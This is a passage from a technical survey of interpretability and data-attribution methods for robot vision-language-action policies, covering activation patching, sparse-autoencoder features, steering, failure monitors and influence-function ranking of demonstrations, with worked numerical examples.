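effect(ℓ) = error with layer ℓ restored − error without restoring it

The error is the difference between the model's prediction and the one that would match the demonstration. A large effect means the changed words affect the action through that layer.

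Reversing directions or leaving the instruction empty strongly affected both models, but naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, naming an absent object had about as much effect as using a synonym. This fits Li's finding that object names work poorly for identifying objects. Directions may have a strong effect because "left" may be the only word that identifies which of two plates to use, while the scene already shows what kind of object to pick up.

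The evidence is firmer for GR00T than for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi surveyed the layers with a faster, gradient-based approximation, then checked a selection with exact patching. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.95 for GR00T, where both pointed mainly to the early layers, but only 0.09 for π0.5. With reversed directions, the approximation gave π0.5's largest positive effect, but exact patching gave a negative one. The approximation therefore doesn't reliably show where π0.5 processes language.

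The error also compares every prediction with the original demonstration. If the demonstration goes left and the instruction is changed to "right", a model that correctly turns right gets a worse score, as does one that responds incoherently. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore say they measure whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets the language correctly. They also didn't run the robot, and a change in the predicted action might not alter the outcome of a task, so their results can be consistent with Grant and colleagues' finding that π0.5 completes some tasks without an instruction.

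### Mixing two instructions into a new task

For each task, Li ran π0 on 20 demonstrations and averaged the activations at the instruction's token positions in each layer. He calls this average the task's text latent. Adding it to the activations under a blank prompt raised success from 28% to 94% on the Object suite and from 16% to 82% on the Goal suite.

He then built 20 new tasks out of familiar parts. π0 had learned to put the cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but not to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li kept the instruction for the new task and changed the activations h at the instruction's positions gradually from one old task to the other:

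h ← h + (1 − α)(T₁ − T₂) + α(T₂ − T₁)

α rises from 0 to 1 during the run. At the start, the change pushes the model towards the first task and away from the second. The change is zero halfway through, and by the end it pushes the model towards the second task and away from the first. This raised the success rate on the new tasks from 9% to 83%. Without the change, none of three other models exceeded 21%.

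π0 therefore already had the movements it needed but couldn't combine them from a single new sentence. Much of the gain doesn't require access to the network. When Li simply gave π0 the first task's instruction and switched to the second's halfway through, it succeeded 69% of the time. The new instruction still helped, because mixing under a blank prompt achieved only 25%.

The combined movements were also tied to places. In one task, Li put a carton of orange juice where the wine bottle normally stands and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. He then gave π0 the instruction for picking up the wine bottle and injected the matching activations. π0 picked up the orange juice. On four tasks of this kind, in which the instruction and injected activations referred to a different object from the one in the familiar place, π0 succeeded 85% of the time by going to that place.

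This is more informative than replaying the last layers of the action expert, because π0 was still receiving live images and could have followed the bottle. But it doesn't isolate memory, because the activations at the instruction's positions also absorb information from the images, so averages from the old demonstrations may contain the bottle's old position. Averaging over demonstrations with the bottle in many different places would remove that clue. If π0 still went to the usual spot, the position would have to come from what it had learned in training.

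## Looking for readable features inside robot policies

Activation injection can show that a layer carries a finished movement, but it overwrites thousands of numbers at once and doesn't show what any of them stand for. Several research groups have tried to break a policy's activations into smaller parts that a person can name, such as "the gripper is above the object" or "move slowly". To check a name, they change the part it describes while the robot is running and see whether the movement changes as expected. If this worked reliably, a developer could see what a policy was about to do and correct it without retraining.

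### Reading neurons through the vocabulary

A vision-language-action model still contains the vocabulary of the language model it was built from. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) used that vocabulary to label individual neurons in OpenVLA and π0-FAST. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that writes its actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text.

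Every layer of these models has a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i for the input x, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron contributes. The model's final step converts such vectors into a score for each token. Applying that step directly to wᵢ gives the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. For one neuron in the image-and-text model behind π0, the top tokens included "mouse", "keyboard" and "clavier", the French word for keyboard.

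Häon and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer and looked for a common pattern in at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens. Such patterns were about as frequent after robot training as before, even though the trained model outputs only actions. They then picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons whose tokens related to speed and fixed their activations at a chosen value throughout a run. On ten long Libero tasks, OpenVLA's gripper travelled 27.7% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones.

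On a real arm, steering worked better in one direction than the other. π0-FAST had learned from 75 unlabelled demonstrations of moving a toy penguin, some with a high path and some with a low one. Over ten runs, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, but steering the "high" neurons made little difference. A second task gave the same result for "slow" and "fast", though there the arm executed only the unsteered actions, which the researchers compared with what the steered model would have output. They suggest that the model's usual movement may already be high and fast. Steering random neurons had hardly any effect, and adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

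### What a sparse autoencoder does

Many neurons have no readable meaning, because a network represents more facts than it has neurons and each neuron takes part in several. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder looks for readable directions in the activations instead of readable neurons. It processes one activation vector h at a time:

1. The encoder compares h with a list of learned directions and gives each direction a score.
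2. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. The directions that remain are the active features.
3. The decoder multiplies each active direction by its score and adds up the results. This gives a reconstruction ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖².

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic simple, let each score be the dot product of h with the direction. For h = (3.1, 3.9), the scores are 3.1, 3.9, 4.98 and −0.14. With k = 1, the autoencoder keeps only the largest score, 4.98, and the reconstruction is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98). The loss is 0.0196, less than 0.1% of the squared length of h.

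Researchers have to work out what each feature means, because the procedure doesn't label them. If the third feature is active whenever the gripper is above an object, and only then, a researcher can name it "gripper above object". Real autoencoders are much larger and typically keep 64 or 100 features out of a thousand or more.

### Memorised and general features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on OpenVLA and on two versions of π0.5, one fine-tuned on Libero and the other on the more varied DROID. They judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity corresponded to a recognisable event or scene.

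An interpretable feature can still be very narrow. Some features came on during grasps in any scene. Others stayed on throughout a single episode, or a few episodes that shared a scene, and Swann and colleagues call these memorised. To sort thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand for each dataset and fitted a formula to four statistics. For Libero it is

score = −4.20 + 1.89 × onsets + 1.80 × coverage + 0.52 × strength − 0.36 × run length

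Onsets is the number of times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active. Coverage is the share of episodes in which it is active, strength is its typical peak, and run length is the share of an episode that one activation lasts. A logistic function converts the score into the probability that the feature is general, so a score above zero means a probability above 50%.

In one backbone layer, this method classified 32 of 2,044 features as general in the Libero model and 104 of 2,046 in the DROID model. Across four backbone layers, it classified 97.4% of features as memorised for Libero and 89.2% for DROID. For OpenVLA, the figure was 99.6%. Swann and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on small datasets encourages memorisation.

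They also concede that the formula wrongly counts some general features as memorised. One feature in the Libero model is active at the start of 73% of episodes, when the arm is in its home position, whatever the task. It counts as memorised because it switches on only once per episode, which gives it a probability of 0.27. With two onsets per episode, the probability would have been about 0.70. A feature in the DROID model responds to grasping lids of all kinds and was active in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions mention a lid. It counts as memorised because lids are rare in the dataset.

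The percentages are also less comparable between datasets than they appear, because DROID's formula uses different weights. Under that formula, the statistics of the home-position feature would give a probability of 0.64, so a feature with the same statistics counts as memorised in one dataset and general in the other. A fairer test applies one formula to successive checkpoints of a model training on DROID. The median probability fell only from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 90,000. It was 0.206 in a model whose backbone was shielded from the action expert's training signal. These differences are in the expected direction but tiny, and Swann and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

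Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute the finding itself. At each moment, Swann and colleagues had averaged the activations over all tokens, most of which are patches of the camera images. Ahmed and colleagues encoded every token separately. They listed concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and used a fixed rule to assign them to features as names. A name counted only if the concept was true at least 90% of the times the feature fired on new episodes. In OpenVLA, some names remained accurate at new starting positions and on a task that was not in the autoencoder's training data. No single neurons or random directions qualified for names there.

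This shows that OpenVLA has features with reliable names, but not what share of all its features are general, which is what Swann and colleagues estimated. A policy could have dozens of reliable features among thousands of memorised ones. Swann and colleagues also tried encoding text tokens separately, while still averaging each camera's patches, and found signs of generality in fewer than ten features per layer. They defend averaging by arguing that the natural unit for a robot is the moment in time, which spans many tokens. They also averaged to save storage, because keeping every token for a single layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes.

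### Features tied to events in the movement

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) started from the robot's movement and then looked for features that matched it. They reduced the gripper's path in each run to the few points needed to redraw it with straight lines, within a set error. They grouped similar points from different runs of a task into events, such as a grasp or a release, and kept the events that occurred in at least half of the runs. A feature scored highly if its activation spiked, rose or dropped close to these events, and scored zero if its activation was constant.

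They then set the top-ranked features to zero, one at a time, and measured how often the robot still succeeded on Libero. For comparison, they did the same with the features most active over the whole task and with randomly chosen features.

| Where the feature was removed | No removal | Ranked by events | Ranked by activity | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
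| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the timing of a feature's activity relative to events predicted its importance better than its overall activity did. In π0.5's action expert, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so ranking features by event timing gave no advantage.

The features also weren't specific to the events used to select them. Suppressing a feature chosen for one task lowered OpenVLA's success by 17.8 percentage points on that task and 17.3 points on a different one. A milder edit to π0.5's action expert lowered success by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. Jin and colleagues think many of these features are involved in movements that tasks share, such as reaching and grasping.

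Another control compared the features with directions that didn't come from an autoencoder. Weakening one feature by 40% in the action expert's last layer lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 77.0%. An equally large push along a principal component, a direction in which the activations vary a lot, lowered it to 79.5%, and one along a random direction lowered it to 89.0%. Roughly half of the drop may therefore come just from disturbing the layer.

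The choice of features is also somewhat arbitrary. When Jin and colleagues retrained an autoencoder with a different random seed, at most two of its top five features matched. Ahmed and colleagues report better agreement for OpenVLA, where two autoencoders shared 81% to 83% of their named features, but they compared all the named features instead of the top few.

### Good reconstructions that ruin the behaviour

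If the features contain everything the policy needs, the robot should work just as well when the reconstruction ĥ replaces the original activations h during a run. Grant and colleagues tested this on π0.5, using an autoencoder trained on the average of the 50 action tokens, one for each step of the coming movement. The reconstruction accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the activations, yet the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

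Averaging explains most of this. All 50 steps receive the same vector, so the later layers can no longer tell approaching an object from gripping it or letting go. R² presumably compares the reconstruction with the averaged activations, in which case it doesn't register the lost differences at all. But the effect of averaging depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Success, each token encoded separately | Success, tokens averaged |
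|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |

A good reconstruction can ruin a policy's behaviour even without any averaging. In the example with two numbers, suppose the next layer closes the gripper when −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ is below −0.1. This quantity is −0.14 for the original vector, so the gripper closes, but it is 0 for the reconstruction, so the gripper stays open. The autoencoder lost less than 0.1% of the squared length of h, but the lost part contained all the information about the gripper. The reconstruction loss gives more weight to directions in which the activations are large, whether or not the action depends on them.

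OpenVLA is especially sensitive to such errors. In one middle layer, Jin and colleagues' autoencoders, which encoded each token separately, reproduced 99.9% of the variation, but the robot never succeeded. OpenVLA writes each action as seven tokens and picks each one from 256 possible values, so a small error can change which value it picks. In most failed runs, the actions shrank to almost nothing. The camera image then stopped changing, and the model kept outputting almost no movement. π0.5, which produces continuous actions, succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every layer tested.

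To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues don't replace the activations when they edit a feature. They add only the difference that the edit makes:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

Here z is the list of feature scores, z′ is the edited list, and Dec is the decoder. Everything the autoencoder did not capture stays in h, including the gripper signal in the example. Grant and colleagues report that writing the result back in a similar way removes the collapse caused by averaging in OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T and X-VLA, though their main comparison shows no collapse for GR00T or X-VLA.

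This method is better for editing but can't be used to test whether the features are complete. If nobody edits a feature, z′ equals z and the formula returns h exactly, so the robot performs as well as before even if the features are meaningless.

The results of removing features one at a time are also hard to interpret. Depending on the model, Grant and colleagues saw no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. They infer that several features carry the same concept. A result from Jin and colleagues supports this. Removing a single feature from the first layer of π0.5's backbone barely mattered, but removing 16 random ones together cut success on the Goal suite from 97.8% to 8%. However, a feature whose removal has no effect may instead be irrelevant to the task.

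### Choosing the name first

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, began with a property they wanted to control and looked for a direction that matched it. Their observer is a linear probe, W·x + b, where x is the average activation of a backbone layer. Their controller adds the smallest vector that brings the observer's prediction up or down to a target value:

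u = (target − prediction) × W / ‖W‖²

If W = (3, 4), the prediction is 5 and the target is at least 10, the controller adds u = (0.6, 0.8). This raises the prediction by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, to 10. When the prediction is already within the allowed range, the controller does nothing. The controller adds about 1% to π0.5's computing time.

The table shows how often π0.5 did what the researchers wanted. The wine bottle task used 100 simulated runs per method, and the others used 50 runs on a real arm.

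| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Neurons chosen as in Häon and colleagues | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grip a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a fork, for the blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for the oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

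Choosing neurons by the words associated with them gave very uneven results in these tests. Jin and colleagues also tried this with π0.5 on a robot arm that could approach red or yellow chips. The "red" and "yellow" neurons steered the arm no more consistently than random vectors did. Häon and colleagues had warned that a neuron's meaning can shift between models and tasks.

The controller is the most effective steering method among these studies, but its success doesn't show what the direction it uses encodes. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to 50 runs of the unmodified policy, labelled by what the robot did. If the banana was usually on the left in those runs, the direction could encode "go left" rather than the banana. Swapping the objects' usual places would test this.

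Findings about which models have readable directions have changed. In their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Buurmeijer and colleagues called action-related features in OpenVLA "poorly linearly separable". In their revised paper, they found usable linear information in both kinds of model, with robot positions easier to read than actions.

### What steering can show

Swann and colleagues give the clearest example of a feature whose effect on behaviour matches its label. One general feature in π0.5 is active when the gripper is above an object it is about to grasp. On all three tasks they tried, adding this feature's direction to the activations made the robot go to the object and hover over it without picking it up. Another feature is active while the robot carries something towards its goal. Steering with it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, and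 in one case the robot ran into the basket.

These results show that steering along the directions can cause recognisable behaviour, but not that the directions cause it in normal operation, since steering pushes activations to values they may never reach on their own. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that other features with equally clean activity had little or unpredictable effect. They suggest that later layers may transform the signal, or that a feature can predict an event without causing it.

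Ahmed and colleagues found a case of this in π0.5. One feature is active when the arm is about to move in a particular direction. Fixing it at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. They argue that the feature's name is still correct and that π0.5 encodes the decision with an inverted sign. They may be right, but anyone who relied on the name to steer the robot would have sent it the wrong way. In OpenVLA, feature names worked as expected for 12 of 14 movements.

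A feature may also adjust a movement without starting it. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature in π0.5's action expert by half, the robot lifted a bowl about 1 cm higher. Amplifying the feature did not have this effect when they gave the robot an unrelated instruction.

Steering one feature also can't show whether it encodes an object or the object's usual place, as Grant and colleagues point out. The feature for carrying things to the goal could encode the basket or the spot where it normally stands. Moving the basket before steering would show which.

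Feature names depend on the people who choose them. Swann and colleagues watched videos and wrote down what they saw. Grant and colleagues compared tasks that involve a concept with tasks that don't, so a feature they label "bowl" might respond to something else in the scenes with bowls. Jin and colleagues had an image-and-text model describe the events but say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts, which removes much of the guesswork but can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to include.

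### Warnings of failure

Features would be most useful to a robot's operator if they could be used to predict failures. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) builds on the statistics of Swann and colleagues to distinguish general features that respond to the present situation from those that activate before a later stage of the task. Jin and colleagues used the features' average activity to tell successful from failed OpenVLA runs with 79% to 93% accuracy. The raw activations gave 89% to 98%, so the features had lost some of the relevant information. Both results use averages over the complete run, so neither predicted failures in advance.

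Ahmed and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which named features are on during a run, for how long, and how often they switch. It raises an alarm when the pattern looks unlike that of a successful run. In simulation, they moved and rotated objects until π0.5 failed 30% of the time. The monitor caught 99% of the failures and gave false alarms in 3% of successful runs, while a monitor using all the activations caught 95% with 6% false alarms. The first monitor's typical alarm came 10 steps after a run had started to go wrong, which is early enough to stop the arm, compared with 25 steps for the other monitor.

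On a real arm, the main version of the monitor did not clearly beat chance. The best of the versions specified in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. Its alarms typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, which is about when the attempts went wrong.

The monitor is also meant to identify what went wrong. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy got the bowl's position wrong or started closing the gripper too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, the monitor reports that closing started too early. A language model turns such records into short diagnoses. It identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and about a third of π0.5 cases, roughly as often as a simple mechanical rule applied to the same records.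 Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to their list of concepts, which covers too few stages of a task to distinguish some failures.

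## Tracing a robot's failures to single demonstrations

A monitor may detect that the gripper closed too early, but not where the policy learned to do that. An imitator's behaviour comes from its demonstrations, so one way to explain a failure is to list the demonstrations responsible for it. If ten of 120 recordings taught the robot to close the gripper early, a developer could watch them, delete them and retrain the policy.

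Researchers usually consider a demonstration responsible for a behaviour to the extent that the policy would have behaved differently if trained without it.

### Leave-one-out influence

Let θ(D) be the parameters that training produces from the dataset D, and let f be any quantity measured on the trained policy, such as the probability it gives to a certain action. The leave-one-out influence of a demonstration z is

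f(θ(D without z)) − f(θ(D))

Computing the exact value requires retraining the policy once for every demonstration. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) needed about 15 hours on two GPUs to fine-tune π0 for a single task. Repeating that for 120 demonstrations would take about 75 days.

An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. It works out how the best parameters would shift if z had slightly more weight in the training loss, and how that shift would change f:

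influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here ∇ℓ(z; θ) is the gradient of the loss on z. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. Deleting one of n demonstrations lowers its weight by 1/n, so the estimated effect of deleting z is −influence(z)/n.

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter θ and outputs θ whatever it observes. If it is trained with squared-error loss on four demonstrated actions, 0, 0, 0 and 4, the best θ is their mean, 1. The loss on the last demonstration is (θ − 4)², its gradient at θ = 1 is −6, and the Hessian is 2. If f is the output, ∇f is 1 and the influence is −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3. The estimated effect of deleting the last demonstration is therefore −3/4 = −0.75. The actual effect is −1, because the output would fall from 1 to 0.

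The estimate is too small because it follows a straight line from the current weight, while the true output falls faster and faster as the weight drops. For a mean of n actions, the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, so with 100 demonstrations the error would be only 1%.

### From predicted actions to completed tasks

Influence functions can trace a prediction error back to the training data, but a policy that predicts the expert's actions well can still fail at the task, as the driving policies that copied their last action did. Agia and colleagues therefore chose a different f for their method, CUPID. It is the expected return J, the average result over many runs, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. The performance influence of a whole demonstration ξ is

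performance influence(ξ) = −∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ; θ)

Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because success depends on how the objects move and there is no formula for that. The way round this comes from reinforcement learning. The probability of a run τ is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of what the world does next. Only the policy's part depends on θ. This gives

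∇J = average over runs of R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a′ | o′)

where R(τ) is the return of the run and the sum covers its steps (o′, a′).

The other ingredient is the action influence. For a demonstrated step (o, a) and a step (o′, a′) of a run, it is

action influence = −∇log π(a′ | o′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(o, a; θ)

A positive value means that giving the demonstrated step more weight would make the robot's action a′ more likely. Putting the formula for ∇J into the definition of performance influence yields the paper's main proposition:

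performance influence(ξ) = average over runs of [ (R(τ)/T) × Σ Σ action influence ]

The double sum pairs every step of the run with every step of the demonstration, and T is the number of steps, which the formula assumes is the same for every run and demonstration. Suppose one demonstration's action influences, divided by T, add up to 1 over a successful run and 5 over a failed one. Its performance influence is (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the policy should do better if the demonstration is given less weight.

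The procedure follows directly:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Run it 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot, and record which runs succeed.
3. Compute the action influence for every pair of a demonstrated step and a step from a run.
4. Add these up for each demonstration and run, multiply by the run's return, and average over the runs.
5. Delete the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add those with the highest scores from a new batch, and retrain.

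In simulation, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs on two easier tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one.

### Deleting the low-ranked demonstrations

Agia and colleagues first tested CUPID on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 quality-labelled demonstrations per task from operators of varying skill. They trained diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into actions as the action expert of a VLA does. A rival method, DemInf, selects varied but predictable demonstrations using only the recordings. The demonstrations it kept had better labels than CUPID's, but the policies trained on CUPID's selection consistently did as well or better. Evidently, the demonstrations people judge to be good are not always the ones that help the policy.

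A variant called CUPID-QUALITY also penalises demonstrations with erratic influence scores, and it gave the best results. On a two-armed task called Transport, it beat the published diffusion policy while using fewer than 33% of the 300 demonstrations. The share of data needed depends heavily on the task. About 15% was enough for Lift, the easiest task, but on Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

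Three tests on a real robot arm used data with a known flaw and ran each policy 25 times. In the first, the arm had to tie a rope around a cleat in a figure of eight, and the 160 demonstrations had four levels of quality. CUPID raised the success rate by an average of 38% across its two uses, deleting old demonstrations and choosing new ones, and CUPID-QUALITY did better.

In the TuckBox task, the arm had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the bin, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change not visible on camera, so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The original policy slid the bin every time and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the success rate was between 84% and 88%, similar to a policy trained on data the researchers had selected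 by strategy. DemInf and CUPID-QUALITY both rated the pick-and-place demonstrations as lower quality, and policies trained on the data they selected kept sliding the bin. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, so it could not work without any successes.

CUPID can work from failures alone because each failure has a return of −1, so the demonstrations that most encouraged the failed behaviour get the lowest scores. But the pick-and-place demonstrations therefore ranked highly only because they did little to encourage sliding. Demonstrations of a third strategy that also fails would have ranked just as highly.

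The Bookshelf task is the earlier example in which a background colour misled the robot. The arm had to pull a book out horizontally if it stood alone, or vertically if another book lay on top.

| Demonstrations | Background | Book on top | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | White | No | Horizontal |
| 20 | White | Yes | Vertical |
| 40 | Dark | Yes | Vertical |

Both movements are equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show the horizontal one. With that background, the original policy often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. CUPID mostly deleted demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white, which raised the success rate from 44% to 84%. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present whenever the robot failed, and DemInf hardly helped.

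This is the clearest case of a ranking that points to a cause, but the original policy may instead have been bad at noticing the upper book whatever the background. Deleting horizontal pulls could have helped with that too, because it makes vertical pulls more common. All the test runs had a white background, so testing the original policy in front of a dark one would help distinguish the two explanations.

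### Ranking data without running the robot

Running a robot 25 times for every new task is slow and requires someone to watch it, so *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) went back to using prediction loss. To find recordings in a large existing collection that help with a new task, it scored each recording by its effect on the loss for a few held-out demonstrations of that task. On four simulated tasks, policies trained on data chosen this way were only slightly less successful than those trained on data chosen by the results of actual runs. Prediction loss seems good enough for ranking data, even though it is a poor guide to whether a policy works.

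Dass and colleagues also estimate influence differently. They assume that performance is roughly a sum of one score per training example:

predicted performance = Σ τ(z), summed over the examples z in the training set

For small policies, they fit the scores by training 10,000 policies, each on a random tenth of the data, and regressing performance on which examples each policy had seen. For larger policies, they differentiate through the last 100 steps of training. Neither method needs an inverse Hessian.

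They used the large-policy version to pick 0.5% to 1% of the recordings in subsets of Open X-Embodiment, the fragmented collection behind the camera-angle shortcut. Policies trained on these recordings and at most a few dozen new demonstrations succeeded in 61.0% of real-robot trials on average. The next best method, which picks recordings whose images show similar motion, reached 40.0%. On a robot that did not appear in the collection, the success rate was 64.1%, against 46.2% for the best other methods. In simulation on Libero, the lead was much smaller, 37.8% to 36.4%. The real-robot figures come from one training run per method and 14 to 39 trials per setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

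*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that summing a demonstration's influence over every held-out step can give unstable scores. A step in which the robot picks something up is little help in judging how useful a recording is for driving a screw. The researchers instead keep only each demonstration's largest influence on any held-out step. They also leave out the Hessian and scale every gradient to length 1. In the one-parameter example, every demonstration would then score either 1 or −1, and an action of 1.1 would count as much as an action of 4. With millions of parameters, the gradient's direction carries far more information. Policies trained on the selected data beat similarity-based methods by up to 30.0% on real robots.

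### Billion-parameter policies and simulated demonstrations

The policies in CUPID were small. In *ATHENA*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied CUPID's formula to π0, trained jointly on 50 simulated tasks. They estimate that the original calculation would have taken about 8,055 GPU-hours, and they cut this to 26. Much of the reduction is possible because a linear layer's gradient is the product of a column of errors and a row of inputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ATHENA compresses the 2,000 errors and inputs instead of their million products. It also ranks each demonstration twice, by its influence on its own task and on all the others, and multiplies the two results so that tasks with large gradients don't dominate the ranking.

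With half of the 2,500 demonstrations, π0 succeeded in 43.4% of runs in ordinary scenes, the same as with all of them. In altered scenes, it succeeded in 17.3% of runs with half and 15.4% with all. On six real-robot tasks, the success rate was 68.0% with two thirds of the data and 60.0% with all of it, a difference that could be chance with 150 trials each. With two thirds chosen at random, the rate was only 50.0%, and the difference between that and 68.0% is less likely to be chance.

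Deleting the 10% of demonstrations ranked lowest for π0 raised its success rate in ordinary scenes by 1.3 percentage points. When Xu and colleagues trained another policy, π0.5, on the same reduced data, its success rate rose by 10.3 points, from 57.0% to 67.3%. Differences between training runs may account for some of this, but the result suggests that the scores reflect general defects in the recordings at least as much as anything particular to π0.

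Scores for single demonstrations can also mislead when someone deletes or selects many at once. Suppose the four demonstrated actions are 0, 0, 4 and 4, so the policy outputs their average, 2. The estimated effect of deleting either 4 is −0.5. These estimates add up to −1, but deleting both 4s lowers the output by 2. Selecting the ten highest-scoring demonstrations can be redundant, because the policy may learn the same thing from all of them.

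*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses redundancy by keeping a demonstration's influence on each run separate. Suppose demonstrations A and B both have influences of 4, 1 and 1 on three successful runs, while C has 1, 4 and 1. CUPID adds up each demonstration's influences, so all three score 6. Once TUCO has selected A, it ranks C above B because C has a large influence on the second run, where A has little.

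They used this to choose simulated demonstrations for training a real robot. Each policy learned from ten recorded real runs, and all but one also learned from simulated demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 40 trials per task.

| Simulated demonstrations added | Peg | StackCube | CupCake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| All 1,200 | 17.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 25.8% |
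| 600 at random | 7.5% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |
| 600 chosen by DataMIL | 22.5% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 62.5% |
| 600 chosen by CUPID | 75.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| 600 chosen by TUCO | 82.5% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

The choice of demonstrations matters here, since a random half was no better than the whole set. The value of avoiding redundancy is less certain, because TUCO's advantage over ranking by CUPID's score averaged only 2.1 points in a larger set of simulated comparisons. Zhu and colleagues scored the simulated demonstrations only on successful real runs, so the scores measure support for what the robot did right and can't be used to find the source of a failure.

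### What the formula takes for granted

The influence formula assumes that training has ended at a minimum where the loss rises in every direction. A policy that outputs θ₁ + θ₂ violates this assumption. It fits the actions 0, 0, 0 and 4 equally well with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0 or with θ₁ = 5 and θ₂ = −4, so the loss is flat along one direction and H has no inverse. Large networks have many directions that are flat or nearly so. ATHENA uses a common remedy, which is to add a constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. This makes the calculation possible but changes the result. With λ = 1, the estimate in the one-parameter example shrinks from −0.75 to −0.5.

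CUPID also compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers and replaces the Hessian with a matrix that is easier to compute. It uses one trained policy, although averaging over several would probably be more accurate. For a diffusion policy, even log π(a′ | o′) is hard to compute, so Agia and colleagues substituted the squared size of the network's output, which ignores whether the output is correct. This is an odd choice in theory, but earlier work on diffusion models had found that it predicts the real effect of deleting data better than the training loss, the obvious substitute. With the training loss, the demonstrated steps that scored highest also rarely resembled the steps they had supposedly influenced.

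A ranking can also score well for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being traced. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a behaviour with a known cause in a small language model during reinforcement learning, then tried to find the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. In two of three training runs, it matched or beat the best method that took the behaviour into account. Imitation may be different, but the same check would be easy to run on robot demonstrations. The method of Lee and colleagues avoids this particular problem because it gives all gradients the same length.

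For a VLA, the list is also incomplete, because ATHENA ranks only the fine-tuning demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, π0 had learned from web images, text and many other robots. Xu and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to pretraining data. A ranking of fine-tuning demonstrations could not settle the dispute over where π0.7 learned to use an air fryer, because that dispute is about pretraining data.

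### Explaining a failure or repairing it

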